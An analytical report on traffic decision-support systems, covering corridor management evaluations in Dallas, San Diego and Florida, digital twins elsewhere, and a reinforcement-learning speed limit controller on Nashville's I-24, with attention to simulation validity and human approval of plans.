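It is unclear whether operators still use the San Diego system to choose responses. *NEVFMA Network Emissions / Vehicle Flow Management*, an undated page from the simulation's supplier, Aimsun, describes the project as ongoing since 2011 and the model as running around the clock. It says that monthly reviews had greatly improved accuracy and scoring in the previous year, and that the model now updated its signal timings daily. SANDAG still lists the system as "existing" in its regional plan for transport technology, but its *Technology Planning, Pilots & Partnerships* discusses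 integrated corridor management on its managed lanes as a future opportunity and does not mention a working system on Interstate 15. SANDAG is also developing corridor management features for roads near the Mexican border and expects to finish the project in June 2027.

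## Whether the San Diego and Dallas systems reduced delay

The US Department of Transportation relied mostly on simulation to assess whether the new systems reduced drivers' delay on its two demonstration corridors. The systems in both Dallas and San Diego had acted too rarely for a before-and-after study, and FHWA adds that the evaluators lacked comparable incidents from the two periods. Both regions were also adding road capacity at the time, so a fall in delay could have come from the new lanes rather than the software.

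Even with more incidents, the evaluators could not have observed the delay that a crash would have caused if operators had not responded. Researchers call this the counterfactual. They simulate the crash with and without the response to estimate how the response changed the delay. The detailed results from Dallas show how much this estimate depends on the model.

### Fixed rules and a coordinator in Dallas

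Dallas Area Rapid Transit, the region's public transport agency, led the project on 28 miles of the US 75 motorway. Local frontage roads run directly beside the motorway, and a light-rail line and a major street, Greenville Avenue, are nearby.

The San Diego software assembled plans and ranked them by simulated delay. In Dallas the agencies wrote and approved the plans in advance, and a table of rules selected one. *Dallas Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Demonstration Project* (Miller, Bouattoura and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 400 plans. The rules chose a short diversion to the frontage road if a crash affected at least one lane, motorway speeds fell below 30 miles per hour, the queue was between half a mile and a mile long, and traffic on the frontage road was moving faster than 20 miles per hour. A longer queue called for a longer diversion. If the crash affected two lanes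 and the frontage road was also slow, the rules added Greenville Avenue. They added light rail if Greenville Avenue was slow too, the queue exceeded four miles, and the trains and station car parks were less than 85% full.

Alexiadis and Chu (2016), in *Integrated Corridor Management Analysis, Modeling, and Simulation for the U.S.-75 Corridor*, list one more condition for a plan, based on a 30-minute forecast. The predicted change compared with doing nothing had to be below 0% on the motorway and below 2% across the network. If the measure was travel time or delay, a plan could pass while slightly slowing traffic across the network as a whole.

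The project team had not established how accurate these forecasts were. The prediction software passed its acceptance test in March 2013 because it exchanged data and returned a result, but the model still needed validation, according to the test record. Full operation began in October 2013, and the team added the forecasts later. In August 2015, Miller and colleagues wrote that the team was still assessing the validity and value of the forecast measures.

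In Dallas, a dedicated coordinator reviewed each recommended plan and accepted or rejected it. The cities then switched their own signals to the new timings and checked traffic every 15 minutes. Alexiadis and Chu counted 200 plans issued between December 2013 and December 2014, of which 165 only provided information and 35 called for action on the road. Miller and colleagues' monthly figures show at least 50 plans for action over the same period, still few compared with the more than 1,300 recorded events. The coordinator rejected recommended plans 40 times, so the review was more than a formality. San Diego's system, by contrast, could treat a lack of response as approval.

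### Eight incidents, each simulated twice

To decide what to simulate, the evaluators grouped workdays from before the launch by features such as direction of travel, lanes closed and incident duration. They matched high-delay groups to real incidents from 2014 and simulated eight of these with and without the system. The model, DIRECT, from Southern Methodist University, tracks individual vehicles but moves them at the average speed of each stretch of road, so it is coarser than the microscopic simulation in San Diego.

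The evaluators simulated each incident with and without the system, using the same table of trips for both runs. They adjusted the table until the modelled traffic just upstream of the crash was within 15% of the measured traffic. The measurements came from days when the system had issued a plan, so the evaluators had no measurements to check the run without the system.

The results also depend on how many drivers act on traffic information. Before the launch, the modellers relied on a 2005 survey from Minneapolis and assumed that the system would raise the share of drivers acting on it during a trip from 10% to 18%. After surveys of US 75 drivers, they changed these figures to 26% without the system and 28% with it. More drivers responded than the modellers had expected, but most of them would have done so without the system.

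The simulations gave the following changes in total travel time. A minus sign means that travellers saved time.

| Direction and period | Day in 2014 | Response | Share of such periods represented | Change in person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound afternoon (peak) | 3 September | Information only | 9.5% | −25 |
| Northbound afternoon (peak) | 8 August | Signals and signs | 20.0% | −101 |
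| Northbound afternoon (peak) | 21 April | Signals and signs | 31.4% | −56 |
| Northbound afternoon (peak) | 14 May | Information only | 13.3% | −6 |
| Southbound morning (peak) | 10 September | Signals and signs | 23.7% | −262 |
| Southbound morning (peak) | 2 July | Signals | 32.3% | +101 |
| Southbound afternoon (off-peak) | 23 May | Signals and signs | 28.8% | +1,546 |
| Northbound morning (off-peak) | 5 May | Information only | 11.3% | +130 |

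No saving exceeded 0.3% of total travel time. The average trip became about half a second faster in the peak directions and almost 13 seconds slower southbound in the afternoon. Reliability did not improve in any of the four combinations of direction and period. The evaluators measured it as the 95th-percentile travel time divided by the travel time on an empty road.

Alexiadis and Chu's main result is a saving of 22,004 person-hours a year. They weighted the results by how often such days occur and assumed 250 workdays a year, but counted only the peak directions. The same calculation for the off-peak directions gives a loss of about 115,000 person-hours. Together, the eight simulations show a net loss of more than 90,000 person-hours a year.

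That loss is no more certain than the saving. Nearly all of it comes from one simulated afternoon, 23 May 2014, the Friday before a holiday weekend. The yearly totals also assume far more responses than the system produced. The four peak-direction scenarios with new signal timings represent about 270 peak periods a year, but the system issued only 35 plans for action in 13 months. Better travel information was available on other days too, but the simulated savings and losses on those four days reflect the new timings as well as the information.

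Alexiadis and Chu suggest several reasons for the poor off-peak results. The agencies had developed the plans in 2011 and 2012, and traffic had grown since then. The model also simplified every signal to two phases. Either the plan harmed southbound drivers or the model misrepresented them, and running the same model again could not show which.

The rules used in live operation might have allowed this plan, because it raised travel time across the network by 1.41%, which is within the 2% limit. However, that limit applied to a 30-minute forecast, and the evaluation covered four hours.

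FHWA describes corridor management as a response to major disruptions, such as a closure lasting hours, rather than minor collisions. On 2 May 2014 an incident disrupted US 75 for ten hours, but the Dallas system was not fully working because of coding problems. In a simulation of that day, a full response saved 452 person-hours, or 0.22%, with effects on individual travellers ranging from 85 minutes saved to 190 minutes lost.

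### Benefits and costs

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The total 10-year project cost of implementing Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) strategies* estimated before deployment that the Dallas system would cost $13.6 million over ten years, or $1.62 million a year. If the only benefit were the 22,004 hours saved, each hour would have to be worth about $74 to cover the annual cost. Savings in fuel or emissions could lower this figure, but counting the off-peak losses would eliminate the time savings.

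For San Diego, the U.S. Department of Transportation's (USDOT) *Implementing Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) strategies on the I-15 Corridor* estimated the system's cost at $1.42 million a year. USDOT's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) on the I-15 Corridor in San Diego* (2011) reported a predicted benefit of $9.70 for every dollar spent, based on a 2010 simulation. According to USDOT, modelling after deployment also showed benefits above costs, as well as better travel times and reliability. FHWA warns that such analyses may underestimate the benefits and overestimate the costs. In both cities, the benefit estimates came mainly from a model.

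### The same model in planning, operation and evaluation

In Dallas, DIRECT estimated how traffic would shift during incidents, which helped engineers design the signal plans. It then produced the live forecasts and, later, the evaluation results. Staff from Southern Methodist University and the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, both part of the project team, carried out most of the evaluation runs with a federal contractor.

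When the same model is used to choose a plan and to evaluate it, the evaluation can repeat the error that led to the choice. Suppose 3,000 drivers an hour pass a diversion sign, and the model uses a compliance rate of 30% when only 10% of drivers follow the sign. The live forecast puts 900 vehicles an hour on the side road, so the software recommends the plan and the city gives that road more green time. Only 300 vehicles an hour arrive, and drivers on the cross streets wait at red lights for traffic that doesn't come. An evaluation that also uses the 30% rate will show the benefit that was forecast.

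The Dallas evaluation avoided part of this problem by using the driver surveys, and its off-peak results show that a shared model does not guarantee a favorable result. But the forecast and the evaluation still shared other assumptions. For example, simulated drivers who received traffic information changed route only if the new route cut their overall cost, including time and money, by more than 10%. If real drivers behave differently, both the forecast and the evaluation will be wrong in the same direction.

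The San Diego assessment used macroscopic and microscopic simulation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Agencies that manage multimodal transportation corridors can use AMS methodology* (2018). San Diego's evaluation model, built in 2008, underestimated demand by 20% before the modellers adjusted it. An error of that size can cause a model to miss a traffic jam. If 6,600 vehicles an hour approach a bottleneck that can carry 6,000, a queue of 600 forms within an hour. With 20% less traffic, only 5,280 arrive, and the model shows no queue for a diversion to relieve.

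Ordinary traffic counts can show a shortage of demand. They are less useful for checking how many drivers obey a sign, because some of the drivers who leave the motorway after a crash would have left anyway.

### What better field evidence would look like

Simulation is useful because only it can show the same incident with and without a response. A field study can still compare groups of incidents.

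The most convincing method would be a randomised trial. When a plan qualified and operators considered both acting and waiting acceptable, the software would randomly choose whether to activate the plan or wait. Evaluators would then compare measured delay on the motorway, side roads and cross streets. The trial would exclude incidents in which waiting could endanger anyone.

Such a trial would need many incidents. Suppose the standard deviation of delay across incidents is half the average delay, and responding reduces delay by 10%. Evaluators would need about 390 incidents with a response and 390 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. At Dallas's rate of 35 plans in 13 months, collecting that many would take more than 20 years.

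Simulation could shorten the trial. If a simulation forecast made before the random choice explained three-quarters of the variation in delay, about 200 incidents would be enough, and six corridors like the one in Dallas could provide that many in about a year. The forecast could be biased, because the random choice would still make the comparison fair.

An easier but weaker check would be to compare any stored do-nothing forecasts with the delays that followed on the 40 occasions when the Dallas coordinator turned down a plan. Those incidents might not be typical, because the coordinator may have declined plans mainly when a queue was already clearing.

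### Navigation apps and local limits

FHWA lists several things that decision support systems may leave out, including the routes that navigation apps recommend. Leaving out these routes can make a forecast wrong. In a hypothetical example, a side road has room for 600 more vehicles an hour and the response plan sends it 500, so the model predicts no queue. If navigation apps send another 400, the road receives 300 more vehicles than it can handle, and a queue of 300 forms in an hour.

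The do-nothing forecast is also wrong, because the apps would have moved 400 vehicles off the motorway without a plan, and the side road had room for all of them. The model therefore overstates the plan's benefit, since it counts relief that would have happened anyway and leaves out the queue that the plan creates. A plan that sent another 200 vehicles would have filled the side road exactly. In practice the apps would probably redirect drivers away from the queue, so the control room would need to update its estimate as the incident developed.

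DIRECT included drivers who received live information during the journey, for instance from satellite navigation, and recalculated their best routes every five minutes. It calculated these routes from its own travel times, but an app may use different data and recommend a different road. In the Dallas surveys, drivers consulted apps during the journey on only about 10% of trips, so a model calibrated to those surveys would underestimate the effect of apps where far more drivers use them.

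Other omissions concern what a road or an agency can do at a given moment:

- Diversions may have to avoid schools at the start and end of the school day, as in San Diego.
- Lorries may not be allowed on the alternative route. If 50 of the 500 diverted vehicles are lorries that must stay on the motorway, the plan relieves it by only 450.
- Some authorities do not allow signs to tell drivers to take another route. In one of the simulated Dallas incidents, the sign only announced a closed right lane, which gives drivers less guidance than "Try Greenville Ave."
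- The partner agency may have nobody on duty to change the signals or coordinate the response.

Engineers can add most of these restrictions as rules that specify times and vehicle types. Staffing changes daily, so the system needs a current list of available staff and a fallback plan that requires fewer people. The Dallas system normally operated only from 6 am to 6 pm. The evaluators simulated extending its hours to 8 pm and found no benefit, but they tested only one incident.

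### Gains in awareness and cooperation

Some of the evaluation's findings do not depend on simulated delay. FHWA reports that shared data made agencies in both regions much more aware of congestion and incidents, and that incident reports became much more detailed. Operators said they understood conditions in the corridor better, although there was still room for improvement. Travellers received better information about specific incidents, and agencies that had managed their roads or trains largely separately began to plan responses together.

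These findings are more direct than the modelled savings, because people can say whether they now receive another agency's incident reports. The findings do not show how much delay the better information prevented. Several gains also came from data links and agreements that work without a traffic forecast. FHWA advises other regions to start with the parts they can afford.

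## Newer systems in Florida, Germany, England, Catalonia and Dubai

After San Diego and Dallas had tried their systems, the Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) commissioned one for Interstate 4, the main motorway through Orlando. The public documents describe the system's concept, design and acceptance tests in detail. They explain how it should choose a response to a crash, but give much less evidence about whether its forecasts are accurate.

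Aimsun's *Central Florida Regional Integrated Corridor Management System* gives the project's dates as March 2018 to March 2023. Southwest Research Institute, a Texas contractor, designed the system, and Aimsun supplied the live simulation, as it had in San Diego. FDOT's District Five, which covers the Orlando region, has its control room in Sanford. The Digital Twin Hub presents the project as a case study, but the district uses "digital twin" for a separate system that estimates turning traffic at junctions.

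### How the system narrows down the plans

Aimsun describes a rules engine that selects response plans, a predictive engine that simulates them, and an evaluation engine that scores them. The simulation model is mesoscopic, like the one in Dallas. It is coarser than San Diego's but can cover a larger network.

The rules engine selects which plans are simulated. *System Design Document for R-ICMS* (Weston, 2020) describes the steps, which begin when SunGuide, the software that Florida's regional control rooms use to manage incidents and roadside equipment, reports an event. The engine checks that the road is on its list, then searches upstream for the end of the queue. It treats a road segment as congested if traffic is slower than a fixed minimum or well below the segment's normal speed. The queue ends where a long enough stretch of uncongested road begins.

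The rules engine then collects the prepared plans that cover the whole queue, and discards a plan if:

- too few of its signals or message signs are available, or a critical signal is unavailable;
- a signal does not have the required timings stored, or already belongs to an active plan;
- the diversion route is too full for an event of that severity.

The simulation can run only a limited number of scenarios at once. If too many plans remain, the rules engine keeps those whose diversion routes have the shortest travel times. It reserves one slot for the do-nothing scenario, so with four slots it can test three plans. If the queue has shortened since the last check, it also tests a return to normal signal timings.

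This saves computing time, but it can remove the best plan before the system simulates it. Suppose four diversion routes take 11, 12, 13 and 14 minutes. The first three are just below the limit at which a route counts as too full, and the fourth is nearly empty. If the system can simulate only three plans, it leaves out the fourth, although that may be the only route that can absorb the diverted traffic.

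A faulty speed reading can have a similar effect. If it makes the queue look longer than any prepared plan covers, the system has no plan to simulate. The operator would see no recommendation and could easily conclude that a diversion would not help.

According to Packard's (2018) *Concept of Operations for SunGuide Software and Integrated Corridor Management System Integration*, the system forecasts the next 30 minutes for the remaining plans. In Weston's design, the simulation scores each plan, and the system removes those that do not exceed a benefit threshold. Engineers can set this threshold separately for each road segment. That could avoid the problem seen in San Diego, where one threshold applied to scored areas of different sizes, but only if the engineers have evidence for each setting.

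Florida requires a licensed traffic engineer to sign and seal signal timings, so during an incident the software can choose only from timings already stored in the signal controllers. A bad forecast can still lead to the wrong choice, but an engineer has approved every option.

### Who approves a plan

A corridor manager in the control room selects a plan or chooses to do nothing. The system then sends an approval request to the agencies that own the signals and other equipment. Once they agree, the manager can activate the plan.

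In Packard's concept, the SunGuide operator also checks the plan and can reject it and record a reason. The operator can edit sign messages, for example when a crash warning and a diversion message have to share a sign that allows only two alternating screens. But the operator has to accept or remove the signal timings as a set, because the agencies have agreed to them together.

As in San Diego, each agency can choose automatic approval or rejection if nobody answers. The profiles Weston describes can also vary by day, hour and holiday. For instance, a city could allow automatic approval during the day and automatic rejection at night. It could also require a person to approve every change at one sensitive junction.

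The manager's power to overrule the agencies grew between the concept and the design. In 2018 Packard wrote that the system would send a plan to SunGuide if all the agencies approved it. Weston's 2020 design lets the manager deploy a plan "regardless of agency approval". In San Diego, a single refusal caused the whole plan to be rejected or put on hold.

An override makes sense when an agency has nobody on duty. It is harder to justify after a refusal, because the local engineer may know something the model does not include. A safer rule would let the manager override when an agency does not respond, but require a conversation with the agency before overriding a refusal.

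The Florida design improves on San Diego's record-keeping. For each device in a plan, it stores the automatic approval profile, the person who acted on the request, the time and the result. An auditor could therefore count how often a person approved a plan and how often a timer did. The system also stores the reason for rejecting a plan, which would help engineers see whether local staff kept correcting the same error.

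In Packard's concept, the signals return to their normal schedule after a set time unless the SunGuide operator reactivates the plan. This prevents a lost connection from leaving diversion timings in place all day. But during a long closure, a busy operator could forget to reactivate the plan, and signs might then keep sending drivers to a road whose signals are back on their normal schedule.

### What the acceptance tests established

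A test plan from FDOT scheduled the final round of acceptance tests for 17 November 2020 and corrections for six days later. The contractors ran the tests on a SunGuide test system, with simulators supplying some of the data, while FDOT staff watched on a shared screen. *Software Test Report Iteration 4 for R-ICMS* (Weston, 2021) lists 36 test cases, all of which eventually passed, although the testers could not carry out every step.

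Eight of the tests covered the choice and activation of response plans:

| Function tested | Result | Correction or gap |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluation of an event | Passed, with five steps untested | The simulation lacked road links beyond the area covered by the response plans |
| Exchange of data with the simulation | Passed | None |
| Suggesting plans to a manager | Passed after correction | The screen now shows only plans above the benefit threshold |
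| Approval by equipment owners | Passed | None |
| Approval and activation by a manager | Passed | None |
| Activation without waiting for equipment owners | Passed | None |
| At least 15 minutes between signal changes | Failed, then passed | New plans can no longer include signals changed for another event in the last 15 minutes |
| Checking an active plan again | Passed after a design change | The screen now always shows the active plan and tracks changes to its equipment |

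These tests found faults that could have caused trouble on the road. Without the 15-minute correction, a second incident could have changed signals that were still adjusting to the plan for the first. A manager who did not see the active plan could also have made a decision without knowing what the signals were doing.

The five untested steps left some doubt about how the system would handle events at the edge of its network. A queue can grow beyond the area for which engineers prepared diversions, and the missing road links lay outside that area. At the edge of the network, a forecast also has to account for traffic entering from roads outside the model.

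But the software could have passed all these tests even if the forecasts were poor. The simulation test required it to send the plans to Aimsun and receive scores in return. If Aimsun predicted that a diversion would take 18 minutes and returned a favourable score, the software would pass, even if drivers then took 24 minutes and the forecast was 25% too low.

None of the 36 test cases compares a forecast with observed traffic. That is normal for an acceptance test, which checks whether a contractor has delivered the required functions. The Dallas prediction software had passed a similar test before anyone validated its model. Engineers need to compare forecasts with later traffic measurements, as in the Melbourne and Dublin tests, to find out whether they are accurate enough to guide diversions.

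The Florida design would allow at least part of that comparison. Weston includes stored scores for every simulated plan and the do-nothing scenario, along with a data service for the simulation's inputs and results. Engineers could compare predicted travel times and traffic volumes with detector data after they activated a plan or chose to do nothing, although they could not check the scores directly this way.

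Florida could not rely on published accuracy results from the earlier projects. Federal evaluators in Dallas and San Diego had planned to measure the accuracy of forecasts made at least 30 minutes ahead. *Data and Modeling Support of Off-Line and Real-Time Decisions* (2020), a study by the Lehman Center for Transportation Research for the Florida Department of Transportation, reports that the evaluators' test plans were available but their results had not been published.

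### Is the predictive engine in use?

FDOT still manages the region's roads as a corridor, but it is unclear from public records whether its operators use Aimsun's forecasts. FDOT's register of transport systems lists the regional system as "Planned", but its *November 2025 TSMO Consortium Meeting Summary* (2025) includes regional corridor management among the district's current operations. Both could be correct if the summary refers to the work of managing the corridor rather than to the complete software.

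According to FDOT's *June 2025 TSMO Consortium Meeting Summary* (2025), a presentation covered the district's draft technology plan, which listed quality control and report generation as existing automation in the control room, decision support as a next step, and control as something not to automate. This does not rule out manual use of the predictive engine, but like the earlier evidence, it is hard to reconcile with a fully working automated system.

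The district uses diversion routes. FDOT's *ICM Quarterly Newsletter Q4FY25* (2025) appears to report 109 in one quarter, compared with an average of 128. It estimates that the corridor managers' work saved road users $260,074 in delay that quarter. The newsletter does not mention the predictive engine, so neither figure shows that a simulation chose the diversions or that its forecasts were correct.

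According to the same newsletter, clearing incidents quickly prevented 450 secondary crashes, a benefit valued at $57.2 million. This much larger figure needs even more caution, because the calculation assumes that the chance of another crash rises by 1% for every minute of closure, and compares the average clearance time of 50 minutes with a target of 60.

The result matches a reduction of ten percentage points across the 4,501 events that blocked lanes. If the 1% were instead a relative increase, the benefit would be far smaller. For example, if 5% of closures normally led to another crash, a 10% relative reduction would prevent about 23 crashes rather than 450. In either case, the comparison with a target does not show how long clearance would have taken without the system.

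EPIC Group, one of the contractors, says the system shortens incident clearance and makes travel times more reliable. As in Dallas and San Diego, attributing such gains to the software would require comparing these incidents with similar ones handled without it.

Central Florida has enough diversions to make a field trial realistic. The trial outlined earlier needs about 780 incidents. The district could collect them in less than two years if every diversion were suitable and belonged to a separate incident, while Dallas would need more than 20 years. The evaluators would also need to record whether a forecast influenced each decision.

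### Learned forecasts and missing turning counts

FDOT has also funded a University of Central Florida project to predict traffic with neural networks, estimate how long incidents will last and compare possible responses. The Transportation Research Board's project record, *A Deep Learning-based Network-wide Traffic Prediction Model for Integrated Corridor Management Systems* (2023), lists funding of $401,058 and completion in December 2025.

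Samiul Hasan, one of the university's researchers, told the June 2025 meeting that simulation was costly and slow and could not use real-time data. The last criticism is too broad, since the Lehman Center for Transportation Research describes Aimsun Live as combining real-time data with simulation. But speed is a concern, because lessons from the earlier projects suggested that a plan may arrive too late if it takes more than five minutes to generate.

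The researchers trained their traffic model on 2019 data from Seminole County, north of Orlando. It forecast conditions 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes ahead and performed better than two simpler neural networks. It performed worse during incidents, though the presentation described the result as still acceptable for practical use. The written summary does not give the size of the decline. A control room needs separate figures for incidents, because good forecasts on ordinary days can make overall accuracy look high even when forecasts after a crash are poor.

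The team used 22,469 incidents from 2023 and 2024 on a 23-mile stretch of Interstate 4 to predict how long incidents last. The model placed each incident in one of four duration groups, from 5–30 minutes to more than three hours. Details such as the number of responders and the maximum number of lanes closed greatly improved its predictions, but operators do not have these details when an incident starts.

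A test that uses the complete incident record would therefore make the model look more useful than it is when an operator first needs it. Suppose a crash initially blocks one lane, but the police close two more after 20 minutes. A model given all three closures from the start would have information that the operator lacked. A fair test would use only the information available to the control room at 5, 10 and 20 minutes, and report the accuracy at each time.

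The third part of the project compares responses. The researchers simulated ordinary traffic, incidents and responses on nine miles of Interstate 4 in Aimsun, then trained a neural network on the output. The network should give answers faster than running a new simulation for every incident, but close agreement with Aimsun would not show that real drivers behave as the simulator assumes. In June 2025 the team still recommended pilot studies and work on real-time data connections.

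In a more demanding test, the same group trained an evacuation model on 11 earlier hurricanes and evaluated it on Hurricane Milton, which they had left out of the training data. According to the meeting summary, its forecasts were very good one hour ahead and moderately good six hours ahead. The test was small because it covered only one hurricane.

The district's own "digital twin", HEIDI, has the narrower task of estimating turning counts, meaning how many vehicles go left, right or straight on at each junction. District Five has more than 1,700 signalised junctions. In June 2025, over 900 of them sent detailed signal data every two minutes, but only a little over 200 had cameras that counted turns.

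HEIDI fills the gaps by combining signal data with position data from vehicles. FDOT began the project with the software company Flow Labs in July 2023 and tested HEIDI on an urban road in Lake Mary and a rural one in Sumter County. FDOT reported accuracy of at least 90% and planned to expand to 2,000 signals, including some on diversion and evacuation routes. HEIDI is meant to help staff adjust signals, but the June 2025 description covers traffic estimates rather than forecasts.

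An engineer needs to know how the 90% figure is defined before using it to judge a diversion. Suppose 900 vehicles go straight on at a junction and 100 turn left, but the model estimates 920 and 60. The errors add up to 60 vehicles out of 1,000, which could count as 94% accuracy. That overall figure doesn't show that the model underestimated left turns by 40%, which is the most important error if the diversion depends on that turn.

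The estimates also arrive late for incident response. HEIDI groups counts into 15-minute periods and has a 15-minute delay. If the delay starts at the end of each period, counts for 8:00 to 8:15 arrive at 8:30. A surge that begins at 8:01 could then go unseen for 29 minutes, nearly as long as a 30-minute forecast covers. The delay matters less for routine signal retiming, which can use weeks of data.

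Highways News' *Flow Labs and Florida DOT District Five launch industry-first AI-powered real-time traffic* describes a later live deployment connected to the district's traffic management system. Flow Labs' chief executive said in the article that validation in the pilot had built trust. This is the supplier's account, and accurate counts at pilot junctions would not by themselves show that signal changes based on those counts reduce delay.

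### Landau, Tees Valley, Barcelona and Dubai

Landau in der Pfalz, a town in south-west Germany, began operating its digital twin in 2026. The twin covers about 40 signalised junctions and 2,000 road segments. If most of its live data come from detectors at the signals, it has to estimate traffic on much of the network. Temporary counters on a sample of the segments without detectors would show how accurate those estimates are.

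The Tees Valley system in north-east England can act automatically or through an operator. The risk depends on which actions need approval and how large an area they affect. For example, an automatic diversion could affect several towns before anyone notices a mistake.

The Catalan government's twin of Barcelona's roads dates from August 2026, and the system in Dubai's control centre from October 2026. By early December neither had been through a full year of holidays, bad weather and major events. Early results could reveal large errors but not show how the forecasts perform across the year. In Barcelona, for example, light August traffic would be a poor test of a model that has to handle the autumn rush hour.

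The size, start date and level of automation of these four systems do not indicate how accurate they are. Each owner would need to publish the forecast error at every horizon, with separate figures for incidents, and compare delay with and without the system's advice.

The UK Department for Transport has estimated the benefits of digital twins for different uses, giving a range for each. These ranges are forecasts, not measurements from working control rooms. They can help an authority decide which use to try first, but the authority would still have to show that a system such as the one in the Tees Valley delivers the benefit on local roads.

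## Nashville's Interstate 24, where a policy trained in simulation sets speed limits

On Interstate 24 near Nashville, software chooses the speed limit on 67 overhead gantries every 30 seconds. Operators do not approve each limit, unlike in Florida, where a corridor manager approves each response plan. Researchers at Vanderbilt University developed the method with the Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT). It went live on 8 March 2024 on 17 miles of the motorway, which carries about 160,000 vehicles a day.

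The signs are meant to warn drivers of slow traffic ahead. Speeds in the morning rush can vary by more than 50 mph, and a driver who reaches the back of a queue at 70 mph may run into it. A series of signs showing 60, 50, 40 and 30 gives that driver time to slow down. A TDOT official explained in NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 Smart Corridor* that the limits are legally binding.

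Most variable speed limit systems follow rules that engineers write by hand, but Nashville's uses a rule that a program learned in a traffic simulator. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents it as the first such system on a real road. A follow-up paper, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers its first six months.

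### How the controllers learned

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The rule it learns for choosing an action from an observation is called a policy. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several controllers learn in the same environment. On Interstate 24 each gantry has its own controller, but all use the same policy, so engineers can add a gantry without training a new policy.

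Each controller receives five numbers:

- the traffic speed and occupancy at its own radar sensor, which usually stands just downstream;
- the speed and occupancy at the sensor of the next gantry upstream;
- the limit that the next gantry downstream has just chosen.

Each controller then sets a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. They do this in turn, starting with the one furthest downstream, so a low limit at the queue influences the limit at the next gantry upstream, then the one after that, although no controller has data on the whole road.

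The reward has three parts:

reward = wₐ × adaptability + wₛ × safety + wₘ × mobility

The adaptability term penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term favours limits that fall smoothly from sign to sign before a queue, a pattern that should prevent crashes, but it does not measure crashes themselves. The mobility term favours high limits when the road is clear. The weights wₐ, wₛ and wₘ set the importance of each term.

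Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, in which later rewards count for less:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead would count about 35% as much as an immediate one.

### From the simulator to the road

Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2024) designed the training method in *MARVEL* for real roads, because earlier versions did not meet practical requirements. They used TransModeler, a microscopic traffic simulator, to train eight controllers on a seven-mile, four-lane stretch of motorway with a busy slip road joining it. In the first simulated hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane arrived on the main road and a queue formed. In the second, the flow halved and the queue cleared.

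Only 5% of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs by choice, but they also slowed the cars behind them, so the signs affected more than 5% of drivers. The researchers then tested the policy, without retraining it, on a model of the full 17 miles with 34 westbound gantries, several bottlenecks and different rates of compliance.

This simulator is not a digital twin. The policy was trained in it, but the live system does not use it. The San Diego software simulated the next hour under several plans, whereas the Nashville policy turns five numbers directly into a speed limit, with no forecast or do-nothing scenario. Castro and Barbour (2025), in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, list the advantages as cheaper hardware, easier transfer to other roads and answers in seconds rather than minutes. The drawback is that operators get no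 prediction to compare with what happens next.

TDOT originally planned to train the system on data from the road. Supply problems delayed the signs and radar until June 2023, so the team trained it in simulation instead. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026) concludes from this experience that developers should wait for reliable field data or use data from existing equipment.

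I-24 differs from the simulation in three ways that affect the policy. The road's radar readings are averaged over 90 seconds, so they lag behind a sudden slowdown. The queue in training came from merging traffic, but a real queue may come from a crash. Some gantries have a maximum limit below 70 mph, which the training left out.

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues measured the mismatch between simulated and real data with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that turns one set of values into another. For example, if simulated speeds are 30, 50 and 70 mph and real speeds are 35, 55 and 65 mph, each value shifts by 5 mph, so the distance is 5 mph. They concluded that the policy was robust to this mismatch.

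A small distance would show that the policy receives readings on the real road like those it was trained on, but not that real drivers react to a 50 mph sign as simulated drivers do. Two roads can have the same spread of speeds even if drivers obey the signs on one and ignore them on the other.

The policy also ran in shadow mode on live data from January 2024 until the launch. By December 2024 the team had made 16 software releases, each tested with live data for about a month and then checked with the control room's software. Castro and Barbour write that the system is "now learning from real-world scenarios", but the 2025 paper describes a policy trained in simulation and engineers who revise the algorithm between releases. A policy that kept changing itself on the road would be a safety concern because it could come to behave differently from the version that passed the tests.

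### The fixed rules around the policy

Four fixed rules limit what the policy can put on the signs.

The mask comes first. The national manual on road signs allows a drop of no more than 10 mph between neighbouring signs that lead drivers into slow traffic. Before the policy chooses, the software removes every limit that breaks this rule:

allowed limit ≤ limit at the next gantry downstream + 10

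Speed matching then corrects some extreme choices. If the policy picks 30 mph, or picks 70 mph on a crowded road, the software replaces that choice with the measured speed, rounded up to the next multiple of 10. When it replaces a choice of 30 mph, the new limit can't be more than 10 mph above the next limit downstream.

The third rule lowers any limit above the gantry's maximum, which may be 70, 65 or 55 mph. Operators can set a lower maximum for roadworks or other events. The last rule removes bounces, where a single gantry shows a higher limit than the gantries on both sides of it.

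In this invented example, drivers pass gantries A to E on their way into a queue, and an operator has capped the speed limit on gantry A at 55 mph for roadworks. The software starts with E and works back to A.

| Gantry | Measured speed | Limits the mask allows | Policy's choice | After speed matching | After the maximum | Limit on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 30–70 | 70 | 70 | 55 | 55 |
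| B | 58 | 30–60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| C | 46 | 30–50 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 38 | 30–40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 24 | 30–70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

At C the policy chose 30 mph although traffic was moving at 46 mph, so speed matching raised the limit to 50. After the cap at A was applied, the limits at A, B and C were 55, 60 and 50. To remove the rise and fall, the software gave B the higher of its neighbours' limits, 55, which is the rule in the 2025 paper. The 2024 paper uses the lower limit, which would have put 50 on the sign at B.

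The order of the rules can cause a sudden drop in the speed limit. Suppose the road is clear, every gantry shows 70, and an operator caps D at 50. The mask has already run by the time the cap takes effect, so C stays at 70 and drivers face a drop of 20 mph, which none of the later rules corrects. The control room's software checks the limits before it displays them and may catch the problem, but a careful operator would also cap C at 60.

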